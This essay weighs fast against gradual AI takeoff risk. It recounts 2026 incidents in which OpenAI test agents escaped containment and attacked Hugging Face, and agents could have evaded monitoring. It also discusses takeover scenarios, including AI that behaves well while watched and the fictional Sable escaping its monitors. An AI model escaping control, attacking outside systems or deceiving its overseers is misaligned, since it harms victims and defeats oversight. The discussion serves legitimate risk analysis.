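The arguments of 2017 to 2022 relied on comparisons with smoke and viruses because AI had not yet produced a serious warning shot. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment the company believed was isolated and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

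Other cases soon came to light. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). California also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

These incidents were survivable, and they showed that AI agents could attack outsiders without being told to. They also happened before any takeoff had begun, so even if the takeoff is fast, people will enter it with more warning than Shlegeris's contrast allowed for. Any lasting improvement that follows from the incidents should lower f as well as s. A gradual takeoff still has an advantage only to the extent that people need further warnings from more capable systems and time to respond to them.

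### What the companies did

OpenAI reacted fairly quickly. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But on 20 September another of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

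During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted network access further and improved its monitoring. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

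A reader of Soares's post suggested that a warning might make the leading companies slow down without any change in policy, and hoped this might buy a couple of years. The reader was partly right, since companies did pause, but the pauses lasted only days or weeks.

It is less clear how much the repairs achieved. The second escape came two months after OpenAI disclosed the first, so the first round of fixes hadn't been enough. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most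 of the announced repairs also concerned containment, which is useful but doesn't make an AI less inclined to break out.

The episode partly supports both sides of the argument between Wentworth and Shlegeris. A highly visible incident led OpenAI to review its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That is a better result than Wentworth's argument would suggest, since the company looked for faults that most people hadn't noticed. But the public learned about only some of what it found. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were its own reports, not confirmed attacks. It had published 27 of the cases, according to the state's complaint as described in Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese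 report that draws on NBC News.

### What governments did

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, a Democrat and a Republican responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill probably would not have covered it.

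The Senate took longer to act, with Josh Hawley, a Republican, opening an inquiry in a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Two days later, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reported that Democrats and Republicans were questioning the company. By the middle of the month, senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

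The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors that no court can enforce (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly called for a slower pace that month, but Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The next day Hawley held a hearing on making companies liable for attacks by their agents. His support for liability put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

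The strongest legal response so far came on 16 November, when California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. The state wants a judge to make the company change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, so a court order would matter far more than the fines. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

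The dispute over the lawsuit looks a lot like Yudkowsky's example of smoke, a warning sign whose meaning people can argue about. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismissed "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. Both accounts could be partly true, but they call for different remedies, because stricter management at OpenAI would do little about a problem that every developer has.

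Voters may force a larger response. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's prediction that people would stay too embarrassed to show concern. But the poll combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Many may have been thinking about electricity bills.

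As late as November, Congress had made no major push for safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Senate Democrats want to start on AI legislation in January, and Ted Cruz, a senior Republican, has said he hopes the two parties can agree on catastrophic risk. But the president can veto any bill they pass, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any effort would take.

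### Ten weeks for one round of repairs

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | 2 |
| OpenAI announces its first pause | 18 August | 28 |
| Hawley opens a Senate inquiry | 9 September | 50 |
| Another OpenAI model reaches the internet | 20 September | 61 |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | 29 September | 70 |
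| OpenAI resumes training after its security overhaul | 1 October | 72 |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 118 |
| The AI Kill Switch Act is still in committee | 26 November | 128 |

About ten weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI had made repairs it trusted enough to resume training. After more than four months, Congress had passed neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill on the oversight of advanced AI.

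If a three-month takeoff had begun on the day of the disclosure, OpenAI would have finished its overhaul less than three weeks before the takeoff ended, and its systems would have become far more capable while it worked. METR and Redwood would have published their findings the day after the takeoff ended, and California would have sued almost four weeks after that. In a one-month takeoff, the world's response would have been little more than a partial pause in training and a bill that didn't cover the incident.

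A two-year takeoff would have allowed about ten rounds of repair at the same pace. It would also have given the new Congress roughly 18 months to pass a law and regulators some time to enforce it. The process usually takes six to ten years, but a crisis can shorten that. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A deadly AI incident might produce a law that quickly, even during a takeoff of a few months. But a law Congress writes in six weeks could easily miss the real problem, as the AI Kill Switch Act apparently did.

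Based on this one episode, a reasonable guess for c might be 0.3 to 0.6 if the takeoff lasts several years, and close to zero if it lasts a few months. Companies responded and politicians of both parties took an interest, even though the harm was modest and nobody died. But the first repairs failed, the president refused to slow anything down, and nobody has shown that the models have become safer. In the illustration above, a c of 0.3 to 0.6 means that a gradual takeoff has a 38% to 59% chance of catastrophe and that fast takeoffs account for 37% to 47% of the danger.

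## How much danger remains in a gradual takeoff

With p at 0.3 and f at 0.8, fast takeoffs account for most of the danger only if the chance of catastrophe in a gradual takeoff, s, is below 34%. The running example uses 20%. Whether that is realistic depends on how people could lose control of the future when AI takes years to pull ahead of them. A single project might still get far enough ahead to take over the world, but a catastrophe might also happen without any project in the lead.

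### Leads and the length of a takeoff

A lead is most dangerous when it is long relative to the takeoff. Suppose AI becomes a thousand times as capable during the takeoff, growing at a steady percentage rate, and the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts T months, where T is at least six, the leader's AI is 1,000^(6/T) times as capable as the rival's.

| Length of takeoff | Leader's advantage over a rival six months behind |
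|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,000 times |
| 1 year | 32 times |
| 2 years | 5.6 times |
| 5 years | 2 times |
| 10 years | 1.4 times |

Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive. It is hard to imagine a company overpowering the rest of the world with an AI twice as good as anyone else's, but fairly easy to imagine it with one a thousand times as good. Most of the change comes between six months and two years, so a takeoff that only just counts as gradual may still be quite dangerous in this respect.

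The table assumes that the lead stays at six months. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the leader might maintain or extend its lead. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage even in the kind of gradual takeoff Christiano expected, which would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo started from military history, noting that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had a nine-in-ten chance of defeating the entire world. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and a lead of about four months when it is 100 times as fast.

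He also thought the leader could keep its secrets for that long, because faster research wouldn't make people leak or spy much faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. A leading AI project could use everyone else's published research and hide its own, so it wouldn't have to out-invent the rest of the world combined.

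Kokotajlo later described a serious mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose rivals discover 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, so it is three years ahead. If everyone then works 10 times as fast, the rivals need less than four months to find those 300 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas. At the old speed, 3,000 ideas would have been a 30-year lead, so the acceleration hasn't brought the leader any closer to a decisive advantage.

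He compares the projects to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If they accelerate identically, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart, as would happen if every project kept all its ideas secret. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research would, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. A company could still keep its lead by doing enough of the research itself. Kokotajlo thinks 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

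Christiano had objected on other grounds. He expected projects that traded with the rest of the economy to progress much faster than those that hoarded everything, because a project needs chips, energy and other people's private inventions. Another reader pointed out that a company can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo was less reassured by that distinction, because he was imagining a company that came under the control of its own AI systems and then gained control of the US government through lobbying and activism, without a war.

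This route to catastrophe seems unlikely if the takeoff lasts a decade and researchers publish most of what they find, but it is a real danger if the takeoff lasts two or three years and a few companies do most of the work in secret.

### Catastrophe without a leader

Kokotajlo ended his review by saying that he now thought the most plausible disaster was some version of one Christiano had described. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control even if no AI ever leaps ahead of the rest.

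The slower of the two scenarios starts from the fact that AI is easiest to train on things people can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to reduce crime, and easier for a company to measure whether an AI persuaded its customers than whether it told them the truth. The results would look good for some years. But as AI took over more decisions, the measures would drift away from what people want, and fewer people would understand the economy well enough to notice. Reformers would face powerful systems that were doing very well by the existing measures.

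One reason to doubt this story is that people have a lot of practice dealing with bad targets. A manager who finds that staff are gaming a target can change it, and AI could help design better targets. That works as long as somebody can still tell that the target is failing. It is also unclear how bad the outcome would be. Many researchers wouldn't call it a catastrophe if people permanently lost some influence over the future but kept a good deal of it.

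The other account ends more abruptly. Training rewards AI systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well while people are watching. Such systems might cooperate for years. Then a war or a large cyberattack strains the world, some of the systems stop cooperating, and the resulting disorder gives others a reason to stop too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. People can't simply switch the systems off, because by then food supplies and armies depend on them.

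For this to happen, many systems have to share a hidden flaw, and the flaw has to survive years of smaller failures that should have exposed it. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so bad behaviour by many copies at once is a realistic possibility. But they all came from one company's test, and the incident gave people a chance to correct the flaw before anyone depended on the agents for anything important.

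*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI to seek power. Governments and companies treat people tolerably well partly because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can fill these roles, both have less reason to care what people want. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their rulers depend less on taxpayers and often give them less say. People who lose influence in one area can also lose it in another, since a company that no longer needs workers can still lobby for laws that suit it.

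Kulveit and colleagues think competition could keep people from stopping a gradual loss of control, even if they saw it coming, because a company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't. They think this could happen even if alignment worked and everyone had a loyal AI adviser to warn them, as well as votes and property. AI Impacts lists a similar danger, in which competition favours whatever behaviour survives best, even if nobody likes the result, and AI intensifies the competition.

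Competition is a good reason to expect that individuals acting alone couldn't stop gradual disempowerment. It is a weaker reason to expect that governments couldn't, since they have agreed to limit competition before, with labour laws and arms treaties. They would also have years to act, though nothing dramatic might happen in that time to prompt them. Because gradual disempowerment is slow by nature, it adds to the danger of a gradual takeoff (s) but hardly at all to that of a fast one (f).

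Several unlikely catastrophes can add up to a substantial s. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that in a gradual takeoff there is a 5% chance of catastrophe from a decisive lead, 8% from a correlated failure, 5% from gradual disempowerment, and 4% from war or deliberate misuse of AI. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.96) = 20%

That is the s of the running example. Doubling each figure raises s to 37% and lowers fast takeoffs' share of the risk from 63% to 48%. So someone who thinks each of these catastrophes is fairly unlikely, with none above 16%, could still have to conclude that most of the danger lies in gradual takeoffs.

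### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives some idea of which of these dangers researchers took most seriously in 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) answered. Respondents could choose a single hostile AI, either of Christiano's two accounts, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, or some other cause.

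The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. Almost nine in ten gave at least two of the options 10% or less, but they differed on which. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Misaligned AI in general remained the main concern, as the median respondent gave a combined 50% to the single hostile AI and Christiano's two accounts.

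If the single hostile AI scenario covered every fast takeoff, its low average would mean that fast takeoffs made up only about 16% of the risk. With a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, that share would require fast takeoffs to be less than half as dangerous as gradual ones. If they were four times as dangerous instead, the chance of one would have to be below 5%. Neither view was common in the field, so respondents probably counted many fast takeoffs under other scenarios.

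The survey also has a more basic limit for this purpose. Respondents divided up the danger, and someone who thinks s is 5% could divide it the same way as someone who thinks s is 90%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledge that their scenarios overlap and describe the results as signposts to be taken with a grain of salt.

In Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the single hostile AI since entering the field. The researchers warn that these respondents hadn't necessarily come to doubt a fast takeoff, and may have decided that some other catastrophe would probably happen first. The answers are also more than six years old. Respondents gave them before ChatGPT existed and before AI companies had begun to automate much of their own research, and these developments may have made some respondents more worried about fast takeoffs again.

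### When both kinds of takeoff look fatal

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally. Suppose someone with similar views puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.95 in a fast takeoff (f) and 0.9 in a gradual one (s). If the chance of a fast takeoff (p) is 0.3, then out of 100 possible futures, 28.5 end in catastrophe after a fast takeoff and 63 after a gradual one. Fast takeoffs account for 31% of the risk, barely above p.

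By the same numbers, people survive in 1.5 futures with a fast takeoff and 7 with a gradual one, so gradual takeoffs account for 82% of the futures in which people survive. A pessimist of this kind might reasonably want a slower takeoff, since that would double the chance of survival from 5% to 10%. But they couldn't justify putting fast takeoffs first by arguing that most of the danger is there.

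The risk-share version suits people with more moderate views much better, because a person can think AI will probably turn out fine and still believe that most of the danger comes from a fast takeoff. In a large survey by AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher seemed to put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%. If the total is 10%, p is 0.3 and f is four times s, then f is about 21%, s is about 5%, and the risk share is still 63%.

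The philosopher William MacAskill, a critic of the book, may hold roughly this view. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls himself more optimistic than many about AI takeover. But he says he does not believe everything will be fine as long as AI keeps improving at its present rate, and he has argued that people need to slow down the intelligence explosion.

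### Whether the book needs a fast takeoff

The discussion so far accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a gradual takeoff would be nearly as deadly. Collier's *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of their book in the magazine *Asterisk*, argues that they can't justify this claim without a fast takeoff. They claim that people will get only one chance to align a superintelligence and will fail because they can't learn from their mistakes. Collier thinks this makes sense only if today's AI is so unlike the dangerous kind that studying it teaches people nothing. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, she argues, people should get more than one chance. She was surprised that the book gives a fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her essay by denying that his arguments depended on a fast takeoff.

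In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms defends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that most of the book's main claims have nothing to do with the speed of takeoff. These include the claims that developers grow AI systems through training without really understanding them, that the systems are likely to end up with goals nobody intended, and that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more power. To support the claim that there is only one chance, he compares a superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. People might have only one attempt at deflecting it, even though they have flown many spacecraft and learned from them. Similarly, catching a weak AI in a failed takeover might teach developers something useful, but it wouldn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

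The two sides also disagree about the story in the middle of the book. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on a huge number of chips for 16 hours. Overnight, Sable starts to think in a way that its monitors can't follow, and it later escapes. It spreads a disease that gives people cancer, and they hand over more and more computing power in the hope of a cure. Sable considers making itself more intelligent but decides to wait, because it doesn't yet know how to ensure the improved version would share its goals. It becomes a superintelligence only after people have lost control.

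Harms says that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their case doesn't need rapid self-improvement. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) generalizes Sable's hesitation, arguing that an AI capable of improving itself would have reason to fear any more capable system, including an improved version of itself. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than people generally assume, and that regulators should pay more attention to other risks from AI. If he is right, p is lower, but s needn't be. An AI's reluctance to improve itself would also do little to stop a company from training a more capable one.

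In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that her language about an intelligence explosion had been too strong. She still thinks the book needs a radical discontinuity, because its AI, Sable, gains the ability and desire to escape overnight and then takes over within months. Another participant replied that Sable's desires aren't new, since by 2024 AI models had already thought about how to avoid retraining. He thinks Sable has just become good enough to succeed, which has to happen at some point even if progress is perfectly smooth.

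Collier also argued that no single level of intelligence makes an AI able to take over the world. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI is better than human experts but still can't take over without help. For example, the biologists she has asked doubt that an AI could develop the biological technology in takeover stories without a long series of slow experiments. What happens within that range depends on how people respond, and AI will spend longer there in a gradual takeoff. She agrees that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high, and objects only to the claim that disaster is certain.

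Collier and Harms seem closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Harms agrees that a long, slow period of work with weaker AI would help, and that its lessons may well carry over. He is also right that an s of 0.3 or 0.5 doesn't require a fast takeoff. An s of 0.9 requires a reason to think years of experience would hardly reduce the danger, such as a sudden jump in ability. Without such a jump, Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that the problem is too hard, or that people will waste the time they get.

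### Ten more years

They do seem to believe both. In the comments on *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, Shlegeris wrote that, as he understands it, Yudkowsky expects people to fail even if they get a ten-year pause and can use human-level AI throughout it to work on aligning superintelligence. Shlegeris disagrees and considers this a crucial difference between them. Another participant thought Shlegeris had overstated Yudkowsky's pessimism, and that Yudkowsky would still bet on failure but would think the odds of success noticeably better than without a pause.

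Yudkowsky's statements are broadly consistent with the report. In a 2023 *Time* article, he noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and wrote that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. Ten years is far short of that. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity wouldn't solve alignment, "or even try very hard". The book's online supplement repeats that it doesn't matter much whether AI overtakes people quickly or slowly.

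However, none of these statements implies that time is worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban further progress in AI for decades, which would be pointless if extra time achieved nothing. The 2022 remark is partly a prediction about how hard people will try, and a pause in which they did try hard might go better than Yudkowsky expects. Shlegeris's report is probably accurate about a ten-year pause, but it would be wrong to conclude that Yudkowsky thinks speed makes no difference.

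The dispute affects what to work on. One participant was about 60% confident that alignment requires many years of difficult philosophical work that AI can only partly do, and thought it would be crazy to put the chance below 15%. Shlegeris replied that even with a 15% chance that people need a great deal of time, the best strategy might easily be to work on the 85% of cases where they don't.

A single value of s hides large differences, because "gradual" covers takeoffs of three years and of thirty. If alignment takes 30 years of work, a three-year takeoff is almost as dangerous as one that lasts a month, and Yudkowsky is right to treat them alike. If it takes two years of careful testing on systems near human level, the three-year takeoff is much safer. The present evidence doesn't rule out either, though developers have so far made progress by finding and fixing flaws, which counts somewhat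 against the 30-year estimate. For a takeoff of a few years, a value of s from about 0.1 to 0.6 seems defensible. With p at 0.3 and f at 0.8, fast takeoffs account for 77% of the risk if s is 0.1 and 36% if s is 0.6.

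## Whether work aimed at fast takeoffs can change the outcome

If nothing people did now could lower f, there would be no reason to work on fast takeoffs, even if they accounted for 77% of the danger. There is some reason to fear this, because the lack of feedback that makes a fast takeoff so dangerous also makes it hard to do useful work on the problem in advance.

### A hundred times more work

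One reply, from the early-work version of the argument, is that few other people would be working on the fast case. Today's researchers don't yet know what form advanced AI will take. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect this to become clearer in a gradual takeoff, and think there might also be hundreds of times as much safety work.

They can imagine this work getting as much support as work on climate change, or more, once people see that the problem is imminent. Some research goes better in sequence than when many people do it at once, but they expect the amount of work to outweigh this disadvantage. A slower takeoff would also leave more time for sequential work.

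Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expect a gradual takeoff to leave power spread among many AI systems and their owners, since companies would license copies of their AI and competitors would have time to catch up. The balance of power would stay closer to today's, and a single system that turned on its makers would do less damage. They aren't sure that such a world would be better overall.

How much more an extra piece of work helps in the fast case depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose again that every doubling of the total work makes the same difference in percentage points. In the running example, f is 60 points higher than s. If a hundredfold difference in work (about 6.6 doublings) explained the whole gap, each doubling would make a difference of about 9 points.

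Adding 1% to today's work would then lower f by about 0.13 points. In a gradual takeoff, the same work would add 0.01% to the total and lower s by about 0.0013 points. Weighted by the probabilities of a fast takeoff (0.3) and a gradual one (0.7), the reduction in f is about 43 times the reduction in s.

This assumes that a doubling helps as much in a fast takeoff as in a gradual one, which is doubtful. In a gradual takeoff, researchers could experiment on systems close to the ones that worry them. Researchers preparing for a fast takeoff have to rely on theory or on much weaker systems. If each doubling were 50 times less effective in the fast case, the 43 would fall to 0.86, and work on gradual takeoffs would be slightly more valuable.

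The table shows how many times as much a unit of work counts in the fast case, with p at 0.3.

| Total work in a gradual takeoff, relative to a fast one | Fast case equally responsive to work | Fast case 10 times less responsive | Fast case 50 times less responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 100 times | 43 | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| 300 times | 129 | 13 | 2.6 |

So the guess about how much work a gradual takeoff would attract matters as much as the difficulty of the fast case, and it may be too high. Concern about AI had already begun to spread by 2026, before any takeoff. If safety work grows tenfold before either kind of takeoff starts, and still reaches only a hundred times today's amount by the end of a gradual one, then the gradual takeoff itself adds only a factor of ten, and the right row is 10, not 100.

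Work on fast takeoffs can also do harm. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that safety researchers talk a lot about AI that improves itself, which might encourage someone to build it. They have a similar worry about arguments against neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. People who expect a fast takeoff have argued against building neuromorphic AI because it would be hard to understand and control. But an AI that is hard to understand may also be worse at rapidly improving itself, so persuading developers to avoid it could make a fast takeoff more likely.

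### Near-sightedness and calendar time

Researchers' near-sightedness about future AI is a reason to prefer gradual takeoffs, but it is also an objection to working on fast ones now. Suppose today's research has only a one in five chance of applying to the AI that eventually arrives. This doesn't affect the choice between two projects today, because both lose four fifths of their expected value. But a funder who cares about gradual takeoffs can instead save the money until researchers can see what they need to do, while a takeoff that lasts a week leaves no time for this.

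Compared with that option, the advantage of work on fast takeoffs falls from 43 to about 9. Near-sightedness would cancel the advantage completely only if it left today's work with less than a one in 43 chance of being relevant. That seems too pessimistic if the takeoff comes soon. Forethought thinks that if superintelligence comes within a few years, it is especially likely to come from the current kind of AI, which researchers can already study.

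The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has a different reason for starting early. In reply to Shlegeris, he urged people to work on the technical problem now even if they were certain of a gradual takeoff, because research takes time and adding people can shorten it only so much. If someone is going to prove that no AI built by present methods can be safe, it would be far better to have the proof today than in five years. Ideas also spread slowly, because somebody has to refine the arguments and write good textbooks, and some holdouts never change their minds.

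I doubt that many people would dispute this—

but it supports early work in general, and it weakens the case for aiming that work at fast takeoffs. If a hundred times as many people get only ten times as much done, because so much of the research has to happen in sequence, then early work is a tenth of the total in a gradual takeoff and not a hundredth. The advantage of the fast case drops from 43 to 4.3, and a fivefold difference in responsiveness is enough to reverse it.

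### Narrow successes and narrow failures

Wentworth's separate reason for neglecting the easier scenarios is that people will handle them anyway. In the discussion of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a critic accused him of a false dichotomy between worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. Training on human ratings fixes some problems and hides others. If difficulty varies continuously and a threshold somewhere separates survival from catastrophe, better versions of that training could get people past it.

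Wentworth answered that companies would make this kind of progress anyway, because they already train away the faults that customers, engineers and testers can see. On this view, an alignment researcher who joins in changes nothing, even in worlds where the method works. The critic replied that in some worlds the method works only because researchers studied it in advance, for instance by having AI systems debate each other. In others, the critic said, the method fails, but early failures lead people to something better.

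Wentworth then accepted that he was making a substantive claim. He would ignore worlds in which ordinary engineering falls short but the extra research on human feedback makes up the difference, because he thinks they are rare enough. The critic pointed out that Wentworth also put the chance of trial and error failing at close to 1, which leaves little probability for the easy worlds either. Wentworth agreed and said he had given the version of the argument that required him to assume the least.

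Wentworth and the critic never settled what to do if Wentworth is wrong about that near-certainty. The critic would focus on scenarios where people narrowly succeed or fail, even if these were only 5% of the possibilities. Wentworth would still rarely choose to do slightly more of what everyone already does, because if ordinary methods usually worked, he would expect the remaining danger to lie in problems they handle badly.

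This last point seems right, and it is a good guide to choosing projects for a gradual takeoff. But anyone who uses the risk-share version of the argument has trouble dismissing the middle worlds. If f is 0.8, s is 0.2, and the problem is equally hard in both kinds of takeoff, then in 60 worlds out of 100 the outcome depends on how much work and testing people manage to do. Wentworth can avoid this difficulty because he doesn't think takeoff speed matters much, but someone who thinks gradual takeoffs are four times safer can't.

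*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, also treats difficulty as a range. It uses the researcher Chris Olah's scale, on which alignment could be as hard as the steam engine, the Apollo programme or P versus NP, an unsolved problem about the limits of computing. The essay puts the steam engine end within reach and is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP end, but finds little evidence against alignment being as hard as Apollo. People can still check what present models do by reading their output, and the misbehaviour found so far has been easy to recognise, so success with these models reveals little about systems that nobody can check. The calculation with equal doublings assumes roughly this much uncertainty.

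### Counting in log-odds

Yudkowsky explained in his April 2022 post "Death with Dignity" why he distrusts plans that start from convenient assumptions about the world. He called humanity's failure obvious. Since he thought survival was unachievable, he suggested that people aim to die with more dignity, which he defined as humanity's log-odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of catastrophe, so a project that doubles them adds one bit of dignity, whatever they were before.

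In ordinary probability, the same doubling can be worth a lot or almost nothing.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Log-odds are useful to someone near the top of this table. Going from 0.1% to 50% takes about ten doublings of the odds. The first few add little in percentage points, but the last can't happen without them. Log-odds may also help people with different views compare projects, since they can agree more easily that a project doubles the odds than on how many percentage points it adds.

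Log-odds are a poor guide to gambles, though. One reader compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with an even bet between 0.1% and 1%. The bet is better, since it gives a 0.55% chance on average, but its average log-odds correspond to only about 0.32%, so someone who maximised expected log-odds would turn it down. Yudkowsky replied that a gambler who expects many more bets is right to stake only part of his money each time, and that log-odds make sense in the short term for the same reason. That is a fair defence of log-odds as a rule of thumb, but in making it he concedes that the real goal is to raise the probability of survival.

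The difference matters when people choose which kind of takeoff to work on. In the running example, doubling the odds of survival lowers f by 13.3 points and s by 8.9. Weighted by the probability of each takeoff, these reductions come to 4.0 and 6.2 points. For the pessimist with f at 0.95 and s at 0.9, they come to 1.4 and 5.7, so a bit of dignity, which is one doubling of the odds, is worth about four times as much in a gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky counts humanity's overall odds, so his measure doesn't require the mistake of treating the two doublings as equal. But the more hopeless someone thinks a fast takeoff is, the easier progress on it has to be to justify choosing it over work on a gradual one.

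Ordinary probability also gives pessimists a reason to plan for being wrong. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. Doubling the odds of survival in both cases raises the chance of survival by 1.8 percentage points on average, and about 95% of that gain comes from the case where the pessimism is mistaken. On this reasoning, they should mostly work on whatever would help in the hopeful case.

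Yudkowsky warns against assuming something convenient because we would be doomed otherwise. He says people who do this once tend to do it again when they meet the next unpleasant fact. After five such assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a probability of about 0.03%. He thinks the worlds that survive will be those where people kept facing their actual situation and were ready when something unexpectedly went well.

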